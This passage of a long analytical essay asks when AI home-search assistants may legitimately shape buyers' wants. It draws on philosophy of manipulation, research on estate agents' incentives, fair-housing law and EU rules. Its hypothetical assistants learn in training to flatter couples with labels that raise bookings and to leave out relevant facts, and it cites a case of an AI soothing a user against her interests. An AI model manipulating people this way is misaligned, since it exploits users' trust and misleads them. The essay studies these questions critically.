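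Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't pick a single answer here, but he thinks it rules some out, since an adviser fails it if the client ends up disliking the house. To choose among the rest, he would look directly at people's welfare or at what informed people select when they have to choose actively. He also admits that he is not entirely comfortable with a designer meeting the standard by changing what people want, and recalls the last line of Orwell's *1984*, in which the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

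Sugden objects that Sunstein has misdescribed what happens to people like Mary. In his view, a nudge changes the setting in which she chooses rather than replacing an old preference with a new one, and her judgement depends on the setting both before and after the nudge. He uses Sunstein's example of Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor stressed what he would lose without it. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Because his judgement changes with the framing, we can't use it to decide which framing he should have had.

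Sugden's objection is strongest on the day the couple sign. If the adviser has spent a week praising walkable streets, the couple will approve of the house on one, mostly because of that praise. The objection weakens somewhat over time, because owners see their house in many settings that the adviser didn't choose, such as on icy mornings, after visiting friends with a large garden, or when the restaurant below starts playing music until two. If they still approve, their judgement no longer depends much on how the adviser put things. But by then it may have adapted to the house, and with $32,000 at stake, they have a reason not to look hard for faults.

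The standard is hardest to apply when the client's judgements before and after the purchase conflict. She may have welcomed a suggestion and later hated the house. In that case she or the adviser predicted badly, but the adviser respected her wishes at the time. Or she may have said clearly that she didn't want to live in town, been talked into it, and ended up delighted. She would then approve of the adviser's actions by her later judgement but not by her earlier one, and the phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify which takes priority. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar conclusion about life-changing decisions in general. People might be happy whichever way they chose, so the standard gives no unique answer. They think considering welfare might provide one, although it may be impossible to measure two very different lives on the same scale.

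Sunstein's suggestion of looking at informed choosers is easier to use for houses than for most big decisions, because many families have lived both on quiet cul-de-sacs and near shops. An adviser could tell the couple what such families chose the next time they moved, and why. Those choices are less likely to be sour grapes, since the families have tried both and could go back. But people who move often may differ from people who settle, and a family that returned to the suburbs may have done so for the schools. The couple could still learn, before buying, what tends to matter to people who have lived on both kinds of street.

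## When is influence on a client's wants legitimate?

A lie, a useful fact and a flattering label can all raise a client's satisfaction by the same amount, so comparing her satisfaction before and after the advice doesn't show whether her adviser influenced her fairly. Economists and philosophers have mostly judged influence by how it works and whether the person would accept it.

### Does a want count for less because somebody produced it?

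The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Dependence Effect* (1958) that production can't be justified by the wants it satisfies if it also created them. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring the demons on, the effort to find him a shirt would deserve applause. But if he had cultivated them himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich societies were like the man in the second case, because firms pay both to make goods and to make people want them. He added that a want advertising can create is not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

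Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that people learn nearly all their wants from others. He thought the innate ones were probably just food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek didn't develop his taste for Jane Austen by himself. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and nobody concludes from this that poetry is worthless. By this argument, a couple's wish to walk to dinner isn't worth less merely because an AI assistant gave it to them.

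Galbraith's claim was narrower than this reply suggests. He allowed that wants could have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and still deserve satisfying. He objected to using those wants to justify the process that had created them. The property website has 200 houses near shops and only ten with large gardens. If its assistant makes couples want to live near shops, that want may be as good as any other, but the company can't cite their satisfaction as proof that it served them well.

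Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with many others and because other people's example influences consumers much more than any seller does. An AI assistant has more control than the advertisers Hayek had in mind, since it remembers what a couple said, chooses the houses they see and answers their doubts. The couple can still visit the streets, ask their friends and open a rival's website, so Hayek's defence is stronger the less they rely on one assistant. Rival assistants would offer less protection if they ran on the same few AI models and had the same biases.

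### Would the client disown the want?

Philosophers took up the same question in a debate about advertising and autonomy, which roughly means governing your life by desires that are your own. In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington (1982) imagines seeing a television advert for a product called Grecian Formula 16 and suddenly wanting to look young again. He agrees with Hayek that the advert's role doesn't make the desire any less his. For Arrington, whether a desire is your own depends on whether you accept it. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but also has a second-order desire (a desire about his own desires) to be rid of that urge, so the urge isn't truly his own.

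Arrington disowns the craving for steak sauce that one repetitive advert gave him, but says he fully accepts most of the desires he gets from advertising. His best evidence is that he often buys the same product again without regret. Home buyers rarely have this evidence. A couple may not buy another home for 15 years, and if they are content in the meantime, that may be because they have adapted to the house.

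Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replied that many people also have a second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A man may be happy to want a cola but still object to how the advertiser made him want it. If the advert worked by linking the drink to an unconscious wish to be young, he had no chance to weigh that wish, so Crisp thinks he never really made a decision. Both philosophers argued largely from examples. The business ethicist Michael Phillips later gathered evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

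Crisp's argument seems to rule out some influence that people would welcome. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, describes Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist. She doesn't care how he does it. If he succeeds by exploiting an unconscious fear, he has gone around her reasoning, but it would be odd to say that he violated her autonomy. Aylsworth therefore prefers a test from Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*. According to Christman, a desire is a person's own if it meets three conditions:

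1. She didn't resist the way the desire developed when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose the couple learn that the assistant called them "walkable-neighbourhood people" because training had strengthened any phrase that led to more tour bookings. They may well disown their wish for a walkable neighbourhood. If they learn instead that the assistant based the label on their remark about evenings out, they may accept the wish as their own. The label and the wish are the same in both cases, so the test depends on facts about the assistant that the couple can't see and that it may leave out when it explains itself.

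The adviser's purpose matters too. Aylsworth argues that people might accept manipulation that serves an aim they have told the adviser about, but that most wouldn't accept somebody else's profit as a good reason for changing what they want.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman named two problems with his own test. First, what someone would have done if she had paid attention could depend on irrelevant accidents. The couple might not mind the label on a good day but resent it after a bad viewing. Second, people can love a result and hate how it came about. Christman's example is someone who is glad to play the piano but hates the methods of the crotchety old teacher she learned from. Read strictly, his first condition implies that her love of the piano isn't her own, which seems wrong.

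A harder problem is that influence can produce the approval as well as the want. The philosopher Richard Lippke objected to Arrington that if advertising sells people a whole consumer lifestyle, they will naturally approve of the particular desires that go with it. Christman raised a similar objection to an earlier theory: strong enough conditioning could make someone embrace a desire even after learning where it came from. His second and third conditions are meant to exclude such cases. They would probably exclude a brainwashed cult member, but they are much less likely to exclude a want produced by a week of friendly remarks about walkable streets. The couple could reflect calmly and rationally, know exactly what the assistant had said, and still approve of the want because they had come to think of themselves as people who walk.

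### Hidden influence, trickery and carelessness

Some philosophers start from what the influencer does rather than from what the other person would say about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

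Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum belong to the first group. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Robbery at gunpoint doesn't fit this definition, because the victim knows why she is handing over her purse. A couple who come to like a street more because the assistant asked about restaurants before gardens probably don't know why, so they have no chance to resist.

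However, people also call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, and these are hard to miss. An assistant that brought up walkability in every message would be nagging the couple openly. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, side with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who think an influence can manipulate someone who knows about it and understands how it works. A "92% match" label beside a house might raise a couple's opinion of it even if they know it has that effect.

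Robert Noggle's theory belongs to the second group. He thinks a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken or inappropriate. On his view, an adviser manipulates the couple if she tells them they would miss the shops while privately doubting it, but not if she sincerely believes it and turns out to be wrong. True statements can also trick people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of putting someone off a flight by telling her about recent plane crashes. Mentioning the 20-minute drive to a restaurant could mislead the couple in the same way if the adviser knows that the houses near restaurants have small gardens and expects the couple not to ask.

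Noggle's theory is awkward to apply to AI because it depends on what the manipulator considers a mistake. A language model may have no settled view about how much a couple should care about shops, or it may have one that nobody can discover. It would then never count as manipulating anyone, however badly it misled them.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's theory the most influential one but argues that it "fails where it matters most". Klenk has proposed elsewhere that manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, a manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether the influence shows that person a reason to do it. This definition fits an assistant trained on tour bookings quite well, since any remark that leads to a booking is rewarded, whether or not it told the client anything useful. But the definition may be too broad. An estate agent who bakes bread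 before a viewing also doesn't care whether the smell gives anyone a reason to buy, and some people would consider that harmless.

An assistant has to ask its questions in some order and put some house at the top of the list, so it can't avoid influencing people, but this doesn't excuse a developer for picking the order of questions that sells the most houses. The Stanford encyclopedia illustrates this with a story about Jones, who is on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

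In 2025, Cass Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation and worked out how it might apply to AI, deepfakes, nudges and deliberate obstacles to actions such as cancelling a subscription. But philosophers still disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, so any such right would depend on a disputed definition.

### What could an AI system intend?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four things that a definition might include, each of which has problems. They don't offer a definition of their own.

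| Dimension | What it would mean for the couple | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Making couples want to live near shops raises the assistant's score in training | A system may never act on an incentive, and it can manipulate someone by chance without one |
| Intent | The assistant raises walkability because of what that does for its objective | Researchers don't agree on how to define or measure it |
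| Covertness | The couple don't know how the assistant is trying to change what they want | People may misunderstand the system, and asking them about it may prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | The couple end up worse off than if the assistant had said nothing | The answer depends on contested values and on what counts as saying nothing |

Under one definition, a system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system has a mind, or that its designers are any less responsible for it. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent may cover too much. Suppose an assistant tries out random phrases during training and once says "You're walkable-neighbourhood people". The remark could be covert and harmful and could improve the assistant's score, but it would still be an accident.

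Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention formally. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. To check the last condition, researchers would need to know the system's goals and how it expects the world to respond, but a language model has no list of either that they could read. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less of a human manipulator, who need only be pursuing an aim and be reckless about how she achieves it.

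Researchers may be able to learn more about a system's intent by watching what it does when circumstances change. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that this could help measure intent, because a system that keeps adjusting its behaviour to preserve its influence over someone seems to be planning.

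A housing company could run a simple version of this test by giving its assistant the same conversation with the couple twice, first with 200 houses near shops and ten on cul-de-sacs, then with the numbers reversed. The assistant's recommendations should change, but its description of the couple should not. If it calls them "walkable-neighbourhood people" the first time and "quiet-street people" the second, the description depends on the company's stock. This wouldn't prove that the assistant planned to influence them, since it might just be repeating words from the listings, but the label would mislead the couple either way.

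Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The couple know what the nagging assistant is doing and don't agree to it, so it isn't persuading them. It isn't coercing them either, because they can still choose any house they like, and Carroll and colleagues themselves describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option.

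Some researchers avoid defining harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a program that teaches mathematics would be useless if it didn't change what its students believe. A person might also ask a recommender system to get her more interested in mathematics, and her request seems to make the influence acceptable.

### Can clients agree to have their wants changed?

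Ashton and Franklin make such requests central to their proposal. They argue that a recommender system can't distinguish welcome changes in a user's preferences from unwelcome ones without information about her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. Someone might enjoy a film but wish she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A home buyer might love big houses and wish she could be happy in a small one. A system that penalized every change in what she wanted would prevent the change she hopes for along with the ones she would hate.

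People also care about what changes their preferences. The couple might be glad to discover on a Saturday walk that they like living near shops, but object if they formed the same opinion because an assistant kept praising the idea. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask for her consent first, much as film ratings warn people what they are about to see. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and let her correct them.

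They concede that this wouldn't end manipulation, because a system could set out to change the meta-preferences and then satisfy them. Asking for consent could also itself influence the client. "Would you like to become people who walk more?" is a flattering question, and even a neutral question about a purchase can make the purchase more likely. The proposal also requires the system to predict how a remark will affect a particular couple, and nobody has shown that a housing assistant can do this.

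Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, argues that AI systems should avoid preventing legitimate changes in people's values as well as causing illegitimate ones. Suppose an assistant notes on the first day that the couple want three bedrooms and don't mind driving, and then only shows them homes that match. If a Saturday at a park would have shown them that they'd enjoy living near one, the assistant has helped keep them from forming a preference of their own, even though it hasn't tricked or pressured them.

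Ammann's preliminary proposal is that a change is legitimate when the person determines it herself, though Ammann acknowledges that this leaves some cases open. An example in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows why. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, so an assistant designed to respect her self-determination still has to pick one. A client who asks her assistant to hide every house above $450,000, and later asks to see one, creates the same problem.

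### What would a well-informed couple choose?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed that an AI's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choice they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which roughly means being well informed and having plenty of time to think. This standard doesn't depend on intent or secrecy. Under it, the invented story about bad air is manipulative and the true one about the drive is not, because a well-informed client would reject the choice the lie led her to but keep the one the fact led her to.

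Arrington had attacked a similar idea years earlier, David Braybrooke's argument that consumers might want something quite different if they had more objective information and a wider range of products. Arrington called this empty because everyone would want different things in a different world, and in a tropical paradise people wouldn't even want shelter. His objection seems too hasty, because a couple who learn the true driving time are still the same people in the same world, with one fewer mistaken belief.

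Arrington has a better point about how much information is enough. Nobody can know every fact about a product, and many facts don't matter to the choice. So someone has to decide which facts a well-informed person would have in mind, and that decision can bias the choice. The Stanford encyclopedia notes that nutrition labels, though accurate, may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. A list of facts about houses that begins with walking distances could have a similar effect.

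A well-informed couple might also have no single answer, like the cafeteria customer whose choice depended on whether he saw the cake or the fruit first. If the couple would be equally ready to endorse the walkable street and the cul-de-sac, there is no right choice for the assistant to lead them away from. The standard would then allow the assistant to push them towards either, just when a push is most likely to work.

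### Judging the four sentences

Suppose the couple have always driven and have no opinion about walking. Training on tour bookings has made the assistant more likely to bring up walkability. Its only evidence that walkability might suit them is the toddler and the evenings out. What it says about the 20-minute drive is true, but it doesn't mention that the houses near restaurants have smaller gardens. Whichever of its four sentences the couple hear, they end up wanting a walkable street. The table shows whether that influence would be illegitimate.

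| Test | "Does it matter to you…?" | "…a 20-minute drive" | "You would miss having shops nearby" | "You're walkable-neighbourhood people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence, counting the training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery, by the standards of a careful human adviser | No | Yes, if it relies on their not asking about gardens | Yes, it sounds surer than the evidence allows | Yes, for the same reason |
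| Christman's test | Probably not | Perhaps, once they hear about the gardens | Probably | Probably, unless they have come to accept the label |
| Consent beforehand | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably |
| Semi-ideal conditions | Only if they would otherwise choose a garden | Only if they would otherwise choose a garden | Only if they would otherwise choose a garden | Only if they would otherwise choose a garden |

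The answers for Christman's test and for consent are guesses about one imaginary couple, and another couple might react differently. Christman argued that however strange a way of forming choices is, we can imagine someone who would want her choices formed that way.

The tests differ most on the assistant's question. It seems the most innocent of the four sentences, but the couple couldn't easily discover that the assistant asks it because it leads to bookings. If that counts as hidden influence, nearly everything said by an assistant trained on bookings is manipulative. If only the words count, none of the four sentences is hidden, not even the label, although the couple may not notice how it affects the way they see themselves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues run into the same difficulty. A person may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is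 operating, and it is unclear which of these matters.

Tarsney's standard can't distinguish between the four sentences, because here they all lead to the same choice. All four, including the label, are acceptable if the couple would pick the walkable street after careful thought, and all four, including the question, are misleading if they would pick the garden. That seems too lenient on an assistant that tells people who they are on little evidence and happens to be right, and too harsh on one that asked a fair question and got a hasty answer.

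If the couple face these tests after the label has changed what they want, they may approve of the label because of that change. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story along these lines. Her assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, although she would have been horrified by it when she first asked for help. Asking the couple beforehand avoids this problem, but they will not yet have tried living near shops, so they may turn down a change that they would have had good reason to welcome.

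A company could instead ask house hunters who have never spoken to its assistant. It could explain how the assistant came to say each sentence, including the training on bookings and the missing fact about gardens, and ask whether they would accept a want they had acquired that way. This wouldn't settle what the couple should accept, but the assistant's remarks couldn't have influenced the house hunters' answers.

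## What duties do advisers owe, and who pays them?

Philosophers still disagree about what influence is fair, but lawmakers and courts have had to limit how estate agents, financial advisers and doctors influence clients. They did so partly because a client often can't tell whether a suggestion is meant to help her or to raise the adviser's income.

### How pay affects property advice

American real estate agents typically split a commission of 6% of the sale price equally between the buyer's and seller's agents. Each agent passes about half of her share to her firm, according to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, so she keeps about 1.5% of the price. If a seller's agent works two more weeks and raises the price by $10,000, she earns about $150 more. She would usually do better to persuade her client to accept a decent offer now.

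Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared about 3,300 homes that real estate agents owned and sold with clients' homes, in a sample of 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago. After adjusting for differences such as location and condition, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $450,000 house, 3.7% is $16,650, of which a hired agent would keep about $250. Bad advice may not explain the whole gap, since agents may be under less pressure to move by a certain date, or may own homes that are nicer in ways missing from the data.

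Pay also seems to affect which homes buyers see. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011, each with an advertised commission for the buyer's agent. Homes with lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer. The researchers conclude that buyers' agents avoided these homes. They call this steering, in a sense unrelated to race. The incentive is much larger than the one facing a seller's agent. If the commission on a $450,000 house is one percentage point lower, the buyer's agent earns $2,250 less after her firm takes half.

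A newer study of 265,000 listings in 30 American markets also found that agents steered buyers away from low-commission homes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study finds real estate agents steer buyers away from low-commission homes*. Those homes got fewer online views, perhaps because agents didn't send them to clients.

These data all predate August 2024, when the National Association of Realtors changed its rules to settle a lawsuit. Agents must now agree on their pay with a buyer in writing before a tour, and the shared listing databases no longer show what sellers offer to pay a buyer's agent, so the effect may be smaller now. But an AI assistant trained on past sales could reproduce the old bias without earning any commission. It would learn that certain homes rarely sell, and might show them less often.

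### How AI home-search services earn money

Property websites mostly earn money from agents, advertisers and borrowers, and their assistants are free to use. Zillow reported 2024 revenue of $2.2 billion, of which about $1.6 billion came from its residential business, mainly from agents who pay for introductions to buyers, and $145 million came from mortgages. Realtor.com also sells introductions. Homes.com sells agents memberships that give their listings more exposure. Redfin, which has its own agents, has belonged to the mortgage lender Rocket since July 2025.

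A company that sells introductions to agents has little reason to care whether the couple choose a walkable street or a cul-de-sac. It has a strong reason to suggest whatever gets them to contact an agent this week, rather than renting nearby for a year first. A lender also has a reason to discourage renting, and it earns more from a larger loan.

Less is known about paid placement in the assistants' answers. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay free of adverts. None of the property companies seems to have said publicly whether its assistant favours agents or builders who pay the company.

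In the European Union, a company that accepts payment for a higher place in search results must disclose it. That rule suits a ranked list better than a conversation. An assistant on a property site could help a builder who advertises there by telling a couple that they would love a brand-new house, even if it then ranked the new houses fairly.

### What other advisers must find out

In many American states, a buyer's agent owes her client loyalty, confidentiality, reasonable care, obedience to lawful instructions and disclosure of important facts. Some states let agents help a buyer without owing full loyalty. A loyal agent may suggest a walkable street to a couple because she thinks it would suit them, but not because she would earn more from a sale there. If she knows that their drive to work from there would take an hour on weekdays, she should tell them. But she has no general duty to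 investigate how they live, and can do her job properly by finding good houses that match their list of requirements.

A financial adviser has to look beyond what a client asks for. Under American rules, a broker who recommends an investment must make reasonable efforts to learn about the customer's finances, tax position, goals, experience, risk tolerance and need for ready cash. Since 2020, brokers who advise ordinary investors have also had to act in the customer's best interest and not put their own first. If a client asks which technology shares to buy, and the adviser learns that she will need the money for a deposit next spring, he can't properly recommend a risky share just because she asked.

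A similar duty for housing would require an assistant to ask how much money the couple will have left after the deposit, how long they expect to stay and whether they plan to have another child. The duty is to learn the client's circumstances and goals, so it would not support telling the couple that they are "walkable-neighbourhood people" on the basis of a passing remark.

Part of this duty already applies to home loans. US federal rules forbid loan originators to direct a borrower to a loan because it pays them more, unless that loan is in her interest. If one company's assistant finds a couple both a house and a mortgage, the company may face stricter rules about its mortgage advice than about its advice on the house.

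Doctors have a duty that is closer to the problem of the walkable street, because the best treatment can depend on what a patient values. Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argued in 2012 that a doctor can diagnose the disease correctly and still misdiagnose the patient's preferences. They cited research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7% of patients said it was.

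In shared decision-making, the doctor tells the patient that she has a choice, explains the benefits and harms of each option, and helps her work out what matters to her before they decide together. British law requires some of this. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

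A doctor must sometimes raise a concern that her patient hasn't mentioned, but she may not assume that the patient shares it. An assistant that followed this rule could tell the couple about the 20-minute drive to a restaurant, mention the smaller gardens near the shops and ask how much each matters to them. This rule seems best for matters of taste, and the financial adviser's duty seems best for savings and other practical needs. Under either one, the adviser's questions can still influence the answers.

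### When "you would fit in" breaks the law

The federal Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Rules from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) give examples of steering. An agent may not tell a buyer that she would not be comfortable or compatible with a neighbourhood's residents because of one of these characteristics. The agent also may not discourage her for such a reason from choosing an area, by exaggerating its drawbacks or failing to mention its attractions.

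An assistant that infers where a client "would fit in" therefore takes a legal risk, even if it means well. For this couple the risk goes beyond race, because they have a toddler and familial status covers households with children under 18. The assistant can search for a house near a playground if they ask for one, but it may be steering them if it hides flats in the town centre because it thinks people with a toddler belong in the suburbs.

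Some of the audits found that chatbots changed their recommendations when a user stated her race. She could challenge this as a direct difference in treatment. An assistant that responded to her dialect or vocabulary would be harder to challenge, because the company could say it never considered race. She might then need to rely on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate.

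Under HUD's current rule for such claims, the person suing must show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The company can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory practice would serve it too. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove the rule and leave the question to the courts, following an executive order directing agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible.

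Disparate impact claims would still be possible under HUD's proposal, because the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. HUD wrote that the change would not affect any rights or obligations. But *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would have to decide these cases without a test from the agency. That could make a lawsuit over an AI system's recommendations less predictable for both sides.

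In August, HUD (2026) also proposed removing disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funding. This should matter less for AI advisers, since few home-search companies are likely to depend on it. Comments on the August proposal closed on 9 October. The housing organization Navigate points out that the existing rules stay in force unless HUD publishes a final rule. HUD appears not to have published one by early December.

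Federal enforcement may weaken even if the law stays the same. Local fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The NFHA warns that fewer complaints don't mean less discrimination, because many local groups had to cut services. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance, which the NFHA welcomed, saying they would keep enforcing civil rights law, including in housing (NFHA, 2026). But clients are unlikely to complain about steering by an AI assistant, because they don't see what it recommends to anyone else.

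### Manipulation under European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a system only if the system meets every threshold in the table, which applies them to an assistant that calls the couple "walkable-neighbourhood people".

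| Threshold | Does the label meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, since the couple can read the label and dispute it |
| The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Perhaps, if they stop comparing houses properly |
| It causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, if they would have bought the house with the garden |
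| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Perhaps, if the house suits them badly and they would have to pay $35,000 or more to move |

The ban can apply even if the company doesn't intend the harm. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission accepted that a system might learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it to. An assistant that learned to use labels because they led to bookings could therefore be at some risk of breaching the ban. But the Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not harmful manipulation in itself, and one friendly remark about walking would probably fall well short of the ban. A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

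A company is more likely to break the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The directive covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling, and it applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, including those based outside the EU. A company could break it if its assistant praised a street but left out important facts about it, even if this didn't count as manipulation under the AI Act.

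On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in every member state. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 10 has no threshold of significant harm, so companies could break it more easily. But it covers interface design, and it isn't clear whether that includes a sentence that a language model generates during a conversation.

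Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would treat a consumer's decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. An assistant that misled the couple into continuing to chat could therefore break the law before they had viewed a house. The proposal also recognizes that a serious misfortune, which could include a divorce that forces a quick move, can make anyone vulnerable. The Commission left out a general ban on personalized adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, although its impact assessment had favoured one.

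*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the proposal has rules on AI agents that act for consumers. An assistant that only recommends houses might not count as such an agent. Sibony and colleagues say that researchers still need to assess how well the proposal protects people who use AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the law would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force. It would keep a provision that lets countries set stricter rules for property sales.

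### The AI companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to push their own agenda on users, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing some viewpoints over others. OpenAI also wants them to consider the intention behind a request as well as its literal wording. That gives an assistant some room to raise a need the couple haven't mentioned, but not to leave out the smaller gardens to win them over.

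Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about unstated needs. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's deeper goals and unspoken standards without assuming too much about what she "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Claude may try to influence people through evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. As a check, Anthropic says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing her. Claude would fail this check if it called buyers "walkable-neighbourhood people" because that phrase gets bookings.

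Under the constitution, a business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude does, but can't turn it against users' basic interests. A property website could therefore limit Claude to its own listings, but couldn't have it invent a rival bidder to hurry the couple.

These rules describe what the companies aim for in training, and a model may not always follow them. They also cover only the companies' own models, so neither document applies to Realtor.com's RealAssist, which runs on Google's Gemini.

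### Which duties bind an AI adviser now

| Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not to steer clients by race, familial status or another protected characteristic (US) | In force, though HUD has proposed to remove its rule on disparate impact |
| Loyalty to the buyer (US) | In force for many agents, but largely untested for AI assistants |
| To learn the client's circumstances and recommend what suits her | In force for investment advice, but not for choosing a home |
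| To find out what the client values before recommending | Expected of doctors, but not of home advisers |
| Not to use seriously harmful manipulative AI (EU) | In force |
| Not to mislead consumers by statement or omission (EU) | In force |
| Not to use manipulative online interfaces (EU) | Proposed as a general ban in the Digital Fairness Act |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on manipulation | Voluntary |

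American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so any legal duty falls on the company offering it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed about fares. A brokerage that offers an assistant to its own clients would probably find it hard to argue that its duty of loyalty doesn't cover the assistant's advice. A general chatbot company that has never agreed to represent the buyer has a much stronger argument that it owes no such duty.

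Legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed making companies that hold a lot of personal data "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty to their users. These duties could stop an assistant from using the couple's remark about evenings out against them. For now, the law mostly limits how an AI adviser may influence a home buyer and doesn't require it to ask whether she will have any savings left after the deposit.

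## How should an adviser raise a need the client has not stated?

No law or company rule sets out how an AI adviser should bring up walkability with a couple who never mentioned it. Researchers have tested several parts of a procedure, mostly on students and patients, but nobody seems to have tested a complete one on home buyers. The table puts the tested parts in order and adds some checks for a purchase that is hard to undo.

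| Step | What the adviser does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own list | Records what each client wants before suggesting anything | Indirect: students who saw examples first left more out |
| 2. Broad prompt | Says that important things are probably missing, and names broad categories | Good for the warning, weaker for the categories |
| 3. Specific guess | Suggests one need, with the remark behind it, how sure the adviser is and a plausible opposite | Two small studies of a similar dialogue |
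| 4. Trade-off | Shows how much the need would have to matter to change the choice | Fairly good for related methods in medicine, none for homes |
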